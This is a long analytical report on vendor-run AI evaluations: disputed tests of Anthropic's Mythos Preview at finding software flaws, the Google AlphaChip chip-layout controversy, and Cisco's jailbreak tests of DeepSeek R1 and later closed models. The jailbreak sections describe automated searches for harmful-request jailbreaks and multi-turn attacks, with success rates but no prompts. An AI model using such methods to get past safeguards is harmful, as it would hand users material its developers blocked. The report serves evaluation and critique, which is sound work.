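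Vidoc has the better argument here, since nobody told the model which chunk mattered. But Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41 chunks, and that count is necessary to judge the method fairly. If each of those agents raised a false alarm just a tenth of the time, a reviewer would get about four false reports along with the real one. Vidoc also chose a file it knew contained a flaw, as did Semgrep.

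Semgrep's stricter scoring widened the gap. Its top score required an answer to state either the maximum length of the incoming data or the size of the resulting overflow, and no model did so in either FreeBSD test. Vidoc required only that an answer identify the same root cause. Semgrep reports that all three closed models, when given the single function, correctly identified the root cause and "the nature of the bug." That is hard to reconcile with its headline, unless showing a model the right function counts as an extremely revealing hint.

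Semgrep gave 8 out of 8 to both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for describing a rounding problem in the function, but a model could notice that problem and miss the more serious overflow beside it. A reader would have to check the raw answers to know whether either model found the overflow. The written summary also mistakenly gives DeepSeek R1's whole-file scores, five misses and three empty responses, as its results in the one-function test. The one-function tables show that it identified the right function in three or four of the eight runs.

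Vidoc and Semgrep got different results for GPT-5.4 on the OpenBSD flaw, even when they gave the models similar amounts of code. Vidoc reported that GPT-5.4 failed in all three runs. Semgrep found that, given the single function, it named two of the flaw's three components in six of eight runs. Opus 4.6 did better in both tests. It succeeded in all three of Vidoc's runs, and in Semgrep's eight runs it found all three components once and two of them seven times. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time when Semgrep gave it the whole file.

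Vidoc's results are also narrower than its title suggests. It tried both models on five of Anthropic's examples and claimed an exact reproduction in five of the ten pairings. Both models only partly reproduced the findings on FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, a library for secure connections. Vidoc reported these failures clearly in the body of its article.

Neither company ran enough trials to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that finds a flaw in 37% of runs will still succeed in three runs out of three about 5% of the time, and a model that finds it in 10% of runs will miss it in all eight about 43% of the time. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, so eight failures on a whole file do not show that an older model would fail in a search of that size. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep also did not run Mythos Preview on their tasks, but compared several runs of an older model with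 a success that Anthropic had selected afterwards.

### A rerun of AISLE's scanner

AISLE later released a simple scanner that works through whole files, and reported that a cheap OpenAI model had used it to find the FreeBSD flaw for under $100. The scanner asks a model to describe each file, list possible flaws and vote several times on whether each is real. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, written by a security trainer, tested the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, some 20,000 lines of code, using two open-weight models.

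On the first run, the scanner missed the flaw with both models. Gemma 4 cited a safety check that was not in the code and dismissed the flaw. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw but voted for it in only one of three rounds, so the scanner dropped it. Then clearbluejar ran Gemma 4 on the faulty file another 17 times, and it found the flaw every time. With GPT-OSS-20b, the finding survived 11 of 14 repeated votes. A critic who had stopped after the first run could have truthfully reported that the scanner failed with both models.

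The false positives were a bigger problem. In the first full run, Gemma 4 listed 157 possible flaws and the scanner accepted 30. When clearbluejar checked all 30 against the code, only one was real, an unrelated error that could make the software freeze. The other model's run ended with 21 accepted findings, which were also mostly false.

The trainer then added a step that checks whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. It cut the 30 findings to five and the 21 to four, and kept the known FreeBSD flaw in all five trials that included it. This supports AISLE's view that the scaffold matters a great deal. But clearbluejar designed the step in response to the same false alarms it removed, so it may work less well on other software. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand.

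### Tests of Mythos Preview itself

Anthropic invited XBOW, which uses AI agents to attack customers' websites and find their weaknesses, to test Mythos Preview before its release. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reported that in XBOW's tests on websites with known flaws, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 without access to the source code, and 55% fewer when both models could read it.

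Ziegler called the model a major advance but did not recommend it for everything. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was smaller, and Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When XBOW compared the models at equal cost, Mythos Preview was not the best. It was also slightly less accurate than Opus 4.6 (77.8% against 81.2%) at judging whether a command was safe to run on a customer's site. The test set is XBOW's own, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

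Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, published a much less flattering result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) on his website, daniel.haxx.se. A scan with Mythos Preview reported five confirmed flaws in curl, but Stenberg's team concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, and he called the hype "primarily marketing." Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, had already called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*.

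The Mythos scan probably missed a good deal in curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that curl's developers fixed 18 more vulnerabilities in a single release, all of low or medium severity, which people had found in a community effort after the scan. That makes it harder to believe that curl had almost no flaws left to find because developers had already scanned it with several AI tools. But this was only one scan, and nobody has published a comparison that gave Mythos Preview and the other tools the same time and budget on curl.

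The model seemed to do far better in Firefox. According to a SecurityWeek headline, it found 271 vulnerabilities there, more than twice the 112 confirmed bugs that Anthropic had previously found in the same browser with Opus 4.6. But the two searches may have differed in cost and effort, and the earlier one had already removed some of the easier bugs. Firefox is also a different target from curl, with many more features to attack. The Firefox result shows that the model can find real flaws in large numbers. The curl result is more relevant to whether it finds flaws that other tools cannot, and on that question it did not support Anthropic's claim well.

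The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells nothing in this market, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

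Some early comparisons made Mythos Preview look no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gives an innocent explanation. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version than the one Anthropic released to its partners in April. In AISI's first report, for example, the earlier version could not complete a second simulated network, but the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

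Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% confidence intervals overlap (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months), but Mythos Preview also has a clear lead on individual tests with room for higher scores.

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at discovery but that earlier models had been very good too. It thought the new model probably had the advantage of raising fewer false alarms and better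 judging which flaws were serious.

Later measurements bear on AISLE's question of how exclusive the capability was. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By October the gap was six to seven months on the measure used in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a similar gap existed in April, no open-weight model available then matched Mythos Preview, regardless of what small models could do with a function someone had already selected.

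Within seven months, people could download a model with some of the ability that Fort had thought might set Mythos Preview apart. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working Firefox exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than starting from nothing.

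### What each firm sells and what it concluded

| Firm | What it sells | Its main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, with access restricted | The model is a turning point for security and too risky for general release |
| AISLE | A flaw-finding system that can use many models | The system matters more than the model |
| Vidoc Security | Software that finds, checks and ranks flaws | Public models can find the flaws, so checking and ranking them is the hard part |
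| Semgrep | Code scanners | Models do better when conventional software picks their targets |
| clearbluejar | Courses on building AI security tools | Better scaffolding makes a small model useful |
| XBOW | AI-run attacks on live websites | The model is powerful but needs access to the live site |

Each firm's conclusion, including Anthropic's, suits its commercial interests, but several of them could be true at once. Mythos Preview could be far better at writing exploits than any earlier model, and the quality of the scaffold could determine how useful a model is for finding flaws.

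The firms' scores are more reliable than the lessons the firms draw from them. Semgrep, for instance, recommended using conventional software to pick out suspicious code and then passing that code to an AI model. It called this result "not unwelcome to Semgrep." But in its one-function test, Semgrep supplied the function it already knew was faulty, so the test measured how models perform when the selection is perfect, not whether a scanner would have made that selection. Narrowing the code did not always help either, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs even when given only the right function.

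XBOW has better support for the conclusion that suits it best. All the flaws in its test were visible in the source code, yet the models did worse without access to the live website than without the code. Ziegler openly called this "the XBOW value proposition." Another company should repeat the test, because XBOW chose it and provided the tools for attacking the live site, but the result does at least measure what XBOW sells.

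Some of the most useful results went against the interests of the firm that published them. AISLE reported false alarms on repaired code, and clearbluejar reported that 29 of 30 findings were worthless. Vidoc listed the flaws its models failed to reproduce. Anthropic acknowledged that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be difficult to exploit. These admissions are easier to believe than the firms' headline claims because the firms had no commercial reason to invent them.

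### How the AISLE result spread

People soon repeated AISLE's April result in stronger forms than its caveats allow. Fort's own summary was already imprecise. He wrote that eight models "detected Mythos's flagship FreeBSD exploit," but they had detected the flaw, not the exploit. He also described the models as small, cheap and open-weight, but the eight included Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

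Epoch AI later wrote that, according to AISLE, some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort had tested models on two flaws, and only one model had fully explained the second. According to clearbluejar, AISLE's reply was a reminder that less advanced models could also find unknown flaws. But the flaws in Fort's test were already public, and he had shown the models where to look.

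Semgrep made the opposite mistake by overstating how much help AISLE had given. It wrote that AISLE had precisely described how the flaw worked, and that models can reliably find a flaw under those conditions. AISLE's prompts gave only context and a pointed hint, and even with the hint, seven of the eight models did not fully recover the OpenBSD flaw.

Fort made the strongest claim, that AISLE matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he supports this with a count of public credits for discoveries. Anthropic and AISLE each had three in FreeBSD. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one. The projects' maintainers had confirmed these flaws, which makes them much better evidence than the April test.

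The count still favours AISLE in one respect, because the company had been scanning such projects since mid-2025, while Anthropic's April report covered about a month of testing. Anthropic may also keep a flaw confidential for up to 135 days after reporting it. Fort acknowledged that both companies might have findings not yet public. The credits are for flaws found by AISLE's full commercial system, not by the small models he had tested on isolated functions. Neither of his articles compares a small model with Mythos Preview in the same search for unknown flaws.

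## Google's AlphaChip and its critics

Google's main evidence for its chip-layout method, AlphaChip, came from designs the company keeps secret, whereas the flaws in the Mythos dispute were in public software, so any company could show them to another model. Researchers have argued about AlphaChip since 2021, and nearly all the main participants have a product, a job or a reputation at stake.

### What Google claimed in 2021

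A modern chip can hold hundreds of large blocks, called macros, among millions of tiny logic components. Engineers decide where the macros go before they wire the chip, and a bad arrangement makes the wires longer, which wastes power and slows the signals. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Jeff Dean and other Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could place the macros in under six hours. They contrasted it with a baseline "which requires months of intense effort by human experts," according to a report on the dispute in *Communications of the ACM* (2023).

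The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. A second routine arranges clusters of standard cells around them, and the system then receives a score for the whole layout. Wiring the chip in full after every attempt would take far too long, so the score is a rough substitute called the proxy cost:

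proxy cost = wire length + *a* × density + *b* × congestion

A lower cost means a higher reward. Density measures how crowded the components are, congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and *a* and *b* set how much each one counts. To estimate the length of a connection, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the connection must join, then adds its width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

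The system is pre-trained, meaning that it practises on other chips before tackling a new one. Google pre-trained it on 20 blocks of its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and reported detailed results on five more. The paper's three baselines were the work of human designers; RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego; and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

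Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because Google did not release the TPU blocks. Google published code in January 2022, seven months after the paper, but the code differed from the paper. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three San Diego colleagues, found that the paper set the parameters *a* and *b* both to 0.01, while the code set them to 1.0 and 0.5. The code also needed a starting position for every component, which the paper did not mention. Google supplied two important functions only in compiled form, so people could run them but not read them.

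Google's researchers point out that they released all the code for the learning method itself and reported a result on one open design, a processor called Ariane. That was little evidence for such a large claim. Patrick Madden, who studies chip placement at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that every company has secrets, which is why the field has public test designs. Moshe Vardi, a former editor of the magazine, said he would not have published the paper.

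### Three critiques and an investigation

The first critique came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee and others drafted a paper called *Stronger Baselines*, which compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. They let simulated annealing make two extra kinds of change to a layout and gave it as much computing time as AlphaChip. Simulated annealing usually produced better layouts. Google refused to let them publish the draft and fired Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination.

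*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) quotes an internal review that found the draft's conclusions "are not scientifically backed by the experiments." It also quotes a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Chatterjee alleges in his lawsuit that people who worked under Dean ran the review. People outside Google can't tell who is right about the TPU blocks, but they can run their own tests on the 17 public circuits.

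Cheng, Kahng and colleagues presented their study in March 2023, after about a year of rebuilding the missing parts of Google's code and asking its engineers questions. Human experts and simulated annealing beat the learning system in most of the study's tests. The researchers also found that giving Google's code starting positions from a commercial tool shortened the wires by up to 10%, which suggested that some of the system's performance came from that tool.

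In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Madden used the San Diego group's figures to calculate that Google's method needed an average of 35% more wire than RePlAce across 18 designs. Goldie and colleagues reply that even the group's "hamstrung version" of their method beat RePlAce in the study's main results, where RePlAce failed to produce a layout for two of the six designs. Both claims can be true because they refer to different sets of designs.

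Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and former University of Michigan professor, wrote the third critique. He posted it in June 2023 and published a revised version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. Markov compared the *Nature* paper with the internal draft and the San Diego study, but ran no new experiments. He concluded that readers could have no confidence in the *Nature* paper's main claims.

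A careful reader of the paper can check some of Markov's objections. The six hours left out the time spent on pre-training. Five blocks were too few to show an improvement in signal timing, which varies a great deal from run to run. The paper also ran RePlAce on circuits whose components had already been clustered, although RePlAce was designed for unclustered ones. Markov went much further when he accused the paper of "multiple variants of cherry-picking" and of likely data contamination, meaning that the system may have trained on designs much like those in the test. He also suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts in less critical parts of its chips because it preferred its own tool.

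*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023, saying it was investigating doubts about the performance claims. A day later it withdrew a commentary in which Kahng had praised the work. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Kahng had changed his assessment after publication.

*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting." In September, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum in which Google's researchers acknowledged using starting positions. They also reported an experiment on another TPU block in which leaving the positions out did no harm. The outcome counts against the accusation of misconduct, since the investigation included a second peer review. But outsiders could not repeat the new experiment,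 because that block is secret too, and *Nature* had an interest in defending its decision to publish the paper.

### Google's reply and the vendors' licences

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their rebuttal in November 2024. They directed most of it at the 2023 San Diego study, which they called the only substantive content in Markov's article. They mainly objected that the group had not run the method described in *Nature*. Google had pre-trained its system for 48 hours, but the San Diego group had not pre-trained at all. The group had also used fewer experience collectors (parallel programs that generate practice layouts), 26 to Google's 512, and had trained on fewer graphics processors (GPUs), 8 to Google's 16.

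Goldie and colleagues also examined the training records available for four of the study's six test cases and concluded that the group had stopped training too early in all four. The test chips used older manufacturing technology, with feature sizes of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google worked at 7 nanometres and below.

The lack of pre-training is the most serious of these points. Without it, Google's system took 48 hours on Ariane to approach the results it could otherwise reach in six. Goldie and colleagues compare the San Diego study to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had ever seen a game of Go. The San Diego group had replied in 2023 that it could not copy Google's pre-training without the TPU blocks and the code. Google's instructions for Ariane had also said that training from scratch gave results at least as good as those in its paper. Those are good reasons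 for leaving pre-training out, but the study still tested a weaker system than the one in Google's paper.

Google's researchers also cite the company's own chips as evidence. By their count, three successive generations of TPU used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts. They call it absurd to suggest that Google would damage a multibillion-dollar project to protect a research paper. This is a strong answer to Markov's speculation about inferior layouts, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats other methods, because the TPU engineers could have been satisfied with its layouts without knowing what a well-tuned annealing program would have produced.

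They also describe a comparison they never published in full. In May 2020 they tested AlphaChip against two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3, and it beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The researchers say they could not publish such a comparison because "standard licensing agreements with commercial vendors prohibit public comparison with their offerings."

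These licence terms make the evidence harder to judge. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* cites an allegation in Chatterjee's lawsuit that Google got better results from commercial tools before it submitted its paper. Readers therefore have opposite accounts of tests they cannot see. A licence that bans comparisons protects the vendor from bad publicity, but it also gives a claimant an excuse not to publish a comparison that went badly. If a claimant does not compare its product with commercial software, readers should find out whether the licence allowed it before they hold the omission against the claimant.

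Cadence and Synopsys, two of the largest makers of chip-design software, relaxed their policies in 2022 so that academics could share more of their methods, though neither would explain the changes to Communications of the ACM. The San Diego group has published the instructions it used to run Cadence's software, with Cadence's permission, and has reported how well Cadence's placement tool performed. The public record therefore includes a comparison that a commercial tool won, but only a brief summary of another that Google says two commercial tools lost.

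### The San Diego group tests AlphaChip again

The group answered the rebuttal with a larger set of experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper that a journal accepted in December 2025, took up the objections one by one:

- **Pre-training:** they used the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. They also pre-trained some models of their own.
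- **Computing power:** they raised the number of collectors from 26 to 256 but kept 8 GPUs.
- **Training time:** they doubled it from 200 rounds to 400 and restarted runs that failed.
- **Older chips:** they added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's public version of Ariane and enlarged copies of it.
- **Rebuilt code:** they used Google's own compiled program to calculate the final proxy costs.

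The group's AlphaChip run on Google's version of Ariane achieved a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own published run. The group is therefore unlikely to have set the system up badly, at least for this design. It had also improved its annealing program, which now needed a quarter of the processors it had used in 2023.

The table gives wire lengths for five of the 7-nanometre tests as a percentage of AlphaChip's, so a number below 100 means the other method used less wire. The AlphaChip layouts come from Google's pre-trained model. The first three rows give the length of the finished wiring, while the last two are estimates because Google's public file lacks the information needed to wire the chip fully.

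| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | RePlAce | Cadence's tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 100 | 87 | 90 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot | 100 | 82 | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool Group | 100 | 99 | 96 | 85 | 90 |
| Google's Ariane | 100 | 86 | 101 | 79 | 99 |
| Google's Ariane, four times larger | 100 | 88 | 96 | 78 | 98 |

The group wired three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies, for nine tests in all. Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine, and annealing and human experts each used less in seven. AlphaChip also needed much more computing time. On the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, it took about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each GPU as ten ordinary processors, compared with about 900 for annealing and under three for Cadence's tool.

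AlphaChip did better on timing. The usual measure adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, and the group's table shows AlphaChip ahead of annealing in five of the nine tests, though the group wrote six in the text. But this measure is very noisy. When the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on a single design, the total ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so a lead in one run is weak evidence that one method is better.

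The choice of score also affects who wins. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost than the human experts in all nine tests, but the experts used less wire in seven of them. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the proxy cost ranked 30 layouts in the same order as the final measurements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total lateness.

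Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this check because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost. The new version has the same limitation, and comparing only similar layouts tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues also argued that machine-learning systems often work well despite training on imperfect proxies. That may be true, but the finished chip is better evidence of whether a layout is good.

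Some of the new results support Google. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip used 31% less wire than the version trained from scratch. Pre-training also let the system handle the largest copy of Ariane, which it could not do without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues were right that omitting pre-training had seriously disadvantaged their method, at least on some large designs. Annealing still used less wire than the pre-trained system in both cases. The group also found that starting positions no longer helped, although it was now using newer code, longer training and a different version of Ariane.

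The San Diego group's summary table lists no remaining gap on any of Google's objections. This is too generous, because Google's original setup still had twice as many collectors and twice as many GPUs. Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers about the effect of computing power. Goldie and colleagues use it to show that more GPUs give better layouts, while the San Diego group uses it to show that eight are enough. But the relevant experiment stopped at eight GPUs, so it cannot show what sixteen would add.

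The group also tested the method as *Nature* described it, without the newer program that Google now recommends for placing standard cells. The group tried that program on three designs at a reviewer's suggestion, but posted the results online after the reviewers advised leaving them out of the journal paper. The main comparison is therefore more a test of the 2021 claim than of the best system Google could build today. The group's own attempts at pre-training sometimes failed on large or varied sets of designs, and it does not know how much more computing power would fix that.

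The critics' work had reproducibility problems too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for circuit files behind the 2023 study without getting them. The San Diego group has since published its data and scripts, but it admits that nobody can regenerate the exact clustered circuits from 2023, because the clustering program produces a different result each time it runs.

### What each side stood to gain

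Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to cloud customers, so a reputation for superhuman chip design is valuable to it. Dean, its chief scientist, is a senior author of both the *Nature* paper and the rebuttal. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive, a company that works on AI for chip design, after writing the rebuttal, so they could not have disclosed the company in it. But they now have a financial reason, as well as a scientific one, to want people to believe in AlphaChip.

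Markov works for Synopsys, which sells software that competes with AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues accuse him of hiding from readers of his article that he held a senior post at Synopsys and had co-authored *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two studies on which his analysis relied. They add that he admitted his authorship on LinkedIn and later deleted the post.

The charge about Synopsys does not apply to every version of Markov's critique. The April 2024 text of *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) gives his title at the company, "Distinguished Architect," in an author note. A footnote adds that Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s and reviewed the *Nature* paper. The main text of the magazine article does not mention the job, although magazines often name an author's employer in a separate note. Communications of the ACM interviewed Markov for its news report on AlphaChip, which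 introduced him only as a former Michigan professor and named Synopsys among the vendors whose tools AlphaChip had yet to match in public.

The charge about the draft is more serious. In both his preprint and his article, Markov describes the draft as the work of "Google Team 2" and outside co-authors, without saying that he was one of them. In the article he also thanks the draft's authors for their "hard work and dedication to science." If Goldie and colleagues are right, he presented a study he had co-written as separate evidence, and readers could not have learned this from his job title.

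The ACM has reportedly attached an expression of concern to the magazine article, saying that it is investigating what the article disclosed. The article's text as of September 2025 does not include the notice, so the report is unconfirmed, and no outcome is known. Even if the report is accurate, an expression of concern does not mean that the publisher has found anything wrong.

Kahng and Cheng helped create RePlAce, one of the methods that Google claimed to have beaten, so their reputations benefit if AlphaChip does badly. But Kahng had a reason to defend the *Nature* paper, because he had reviewed it before publication and written that its results could "seem magical" to people in the field. Criticising it meant admitting that his praise was mistaken. Their updated study also does little to promote RePlAce, since Cadence's tool beat it on wire length in every test.

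### Which criticisms depend on trusting Markov

A reader who distrusts Markov could set aside everything he wrote and see what remains. Much of the case against the 2021 claim would survive, because it consists of arguments and measurements that other people can check, with no need to take his word for anything:

| Criticism | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| The six hours left out pre-training | Google's researchers give the pre-training time as 48 hours |
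| The paper did not mention starting positions | Google's researchers confirm that they used them |
| Outsiders cannot repeat the TPU tests | Google has not released the blocks |
| Annealing and Cadence's tool use less wire on public designs | The San Diego group has published its data and scripts |

The last item matters most, and others have checked part of it. Cheng and colleagues, the San Diego group, thank several outside researchers and one of the journal's reviewers for independently reproducing their annealing results. They did not repeat the AlphaChip runs, so this confirms only half of the comparison. But anyone with the hardware can repeat those runs using the model that Google released.

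Other criticisms depend much more on trust in the critics. Only people at Google can check the internal draft's results on TPU blocks. Nobody can confirm that Google's training and test designs were too similar without seeing them. Markov suspected that they were, and that Google used inferior layouts out of loyalty to its own tool. He offered possible reasons for both suspicions but had no direct evidence. If Goldie and colleagues are right that he had a part in the draft and didn't mention it, that is a good reason to give these suspicions little weight.

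It would also weaken a seemingly strong argument in Markov's article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which stresses that separate groups of researchers had reached the same conclusions. Markov would belong to one of those groups, his former supervisor belongs to another, and the San Diego group built its annealing program from the draft's description. Their agreement is still useful, but it is not the same as several teams reaching one result independently.

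Readers must also take some of Google's evidence on trust, because outsiders cannot check the 13–4 and 15–1 victories over commercial tools or the claim that AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin with each generation of TPU. A separate team reportedly reproduced the *Nature* results before Google released the code, but that team also worked for Google. Markov says that Google's engineers reviewed the 2023 San Diego study and raised no objections, while Goldie and colleagues say that the engineers raised several.

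The evidence that readers can check supports a narrower conclusion than either side's. On public designs, the version of AlphaChip that Google released generally produces layouts with more wire than good annealing software does, and considerably more than Cadence's tool does, while using far more computation. This does not show that anyone committed fraud, or that AlphaChip failed on Google's own chips. Even Markov conceded that it might help when engineers revise a chip repeatedly, because it could train on earlier versions.

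Google could narrow the disagreement further by running its best version of AlphaChip on the public designs, with as many GPUs as it wants. When Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, neither provided any.

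## Safety critiques from security vendors and rival companies

Google's critics argued that AlphaChip worked less well than the company said. In a dispute about safety, a critic with a commercial interest can profit from arguing that a developer has either understated or overstated a model's dangers.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania announced that R1 had failed to block any of their attacks. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems, and the researchers said their method was similar to the product's.

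They picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an automated program searched for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attack success rate, the percentage of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, was 100% for R1. Fortune (2025) reported that the model "failed every single test."

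Cisco's summary said that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance." The individual rates give a rather different impression:

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 96% | 48 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

Futurism reported the figure for Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported those for Claude and o1. The GPT-4o figure is less certain because it comes from a reader's comment under Cisco's post. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%.

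Llama blocked only two of the 50 requests, so its difference from R1 could easily be chance. The gap of 37 between R1 and o1-preview is much harder to attribute to chance. A more careful headline would have said that R1 was about as easy to jailbreak as Meta's open-weight model and far easier than o1-preview or Claude. That would have been bad news for both DeepSeek and Meta.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms." Cisco's test could not have shown this, because it did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Its other results count against the idea. Llama did almost as badly, although it came from Meta, one of the world's richest technology companies, and the model that did best, o1-preview, reasons step by step as R1 does.

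The post recommended "third-party guardrails," meaning filters from a company other than the model's developer. But the researchers did not report attacking R1 with such a filter in place, so although they showed that R1's own safeguards were weak, readers couldn't tell whether a product like Cisco's would have helped. The post also didn't say how many attempts the program made per request, which affects the success rate. The assessment cost less than $50, however, so an attacker would not have needed much money.

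Other testers have since supported the basic finding about DeepSeek. Adversa AI, another security company, also found R1 easy to jailbreak, according to Futurism. In 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A publicly available attack on the previous model still worked unchanged. FAR.AI has no stake in sales of Cisco's filters, though it does have an interest in people taking AI risks seriously.

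### Cisco's larger test in 2026

Cisco published a much bigger study in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five American companies. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The success rates for seven of the models, rounded to whole numbers, were:

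| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would think GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally safe, and would rule out Nova 2 Lite even though it had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its attack success rate in conversations. A test like the one Cisco ran on R1 would not have shown either of these conversation results.

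Conley and Chang were also more open about the limits of their work. They tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, so the rates don't show how often real users get harmful answers. The study also leaves out open-weight models, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's models are worse than the American ones.

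The report still overstates its results in places. According to its subtitle, closed models "collapse" in longer conversations, but eight of the 15 resisted more than 83% of those attacks, and all three Amazon models did better in conversations than on single prompts. The margins of error may also be too narrow. The 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and the formula treats each attack as a separate trial. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins could be up to about twice as wide.

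Conley and Chang advise buyers to ask developers for both kinds of score or commission independent tests of conversations. Their data support that advice. Following it would also increase demand for the kind of testing Cisco sells.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

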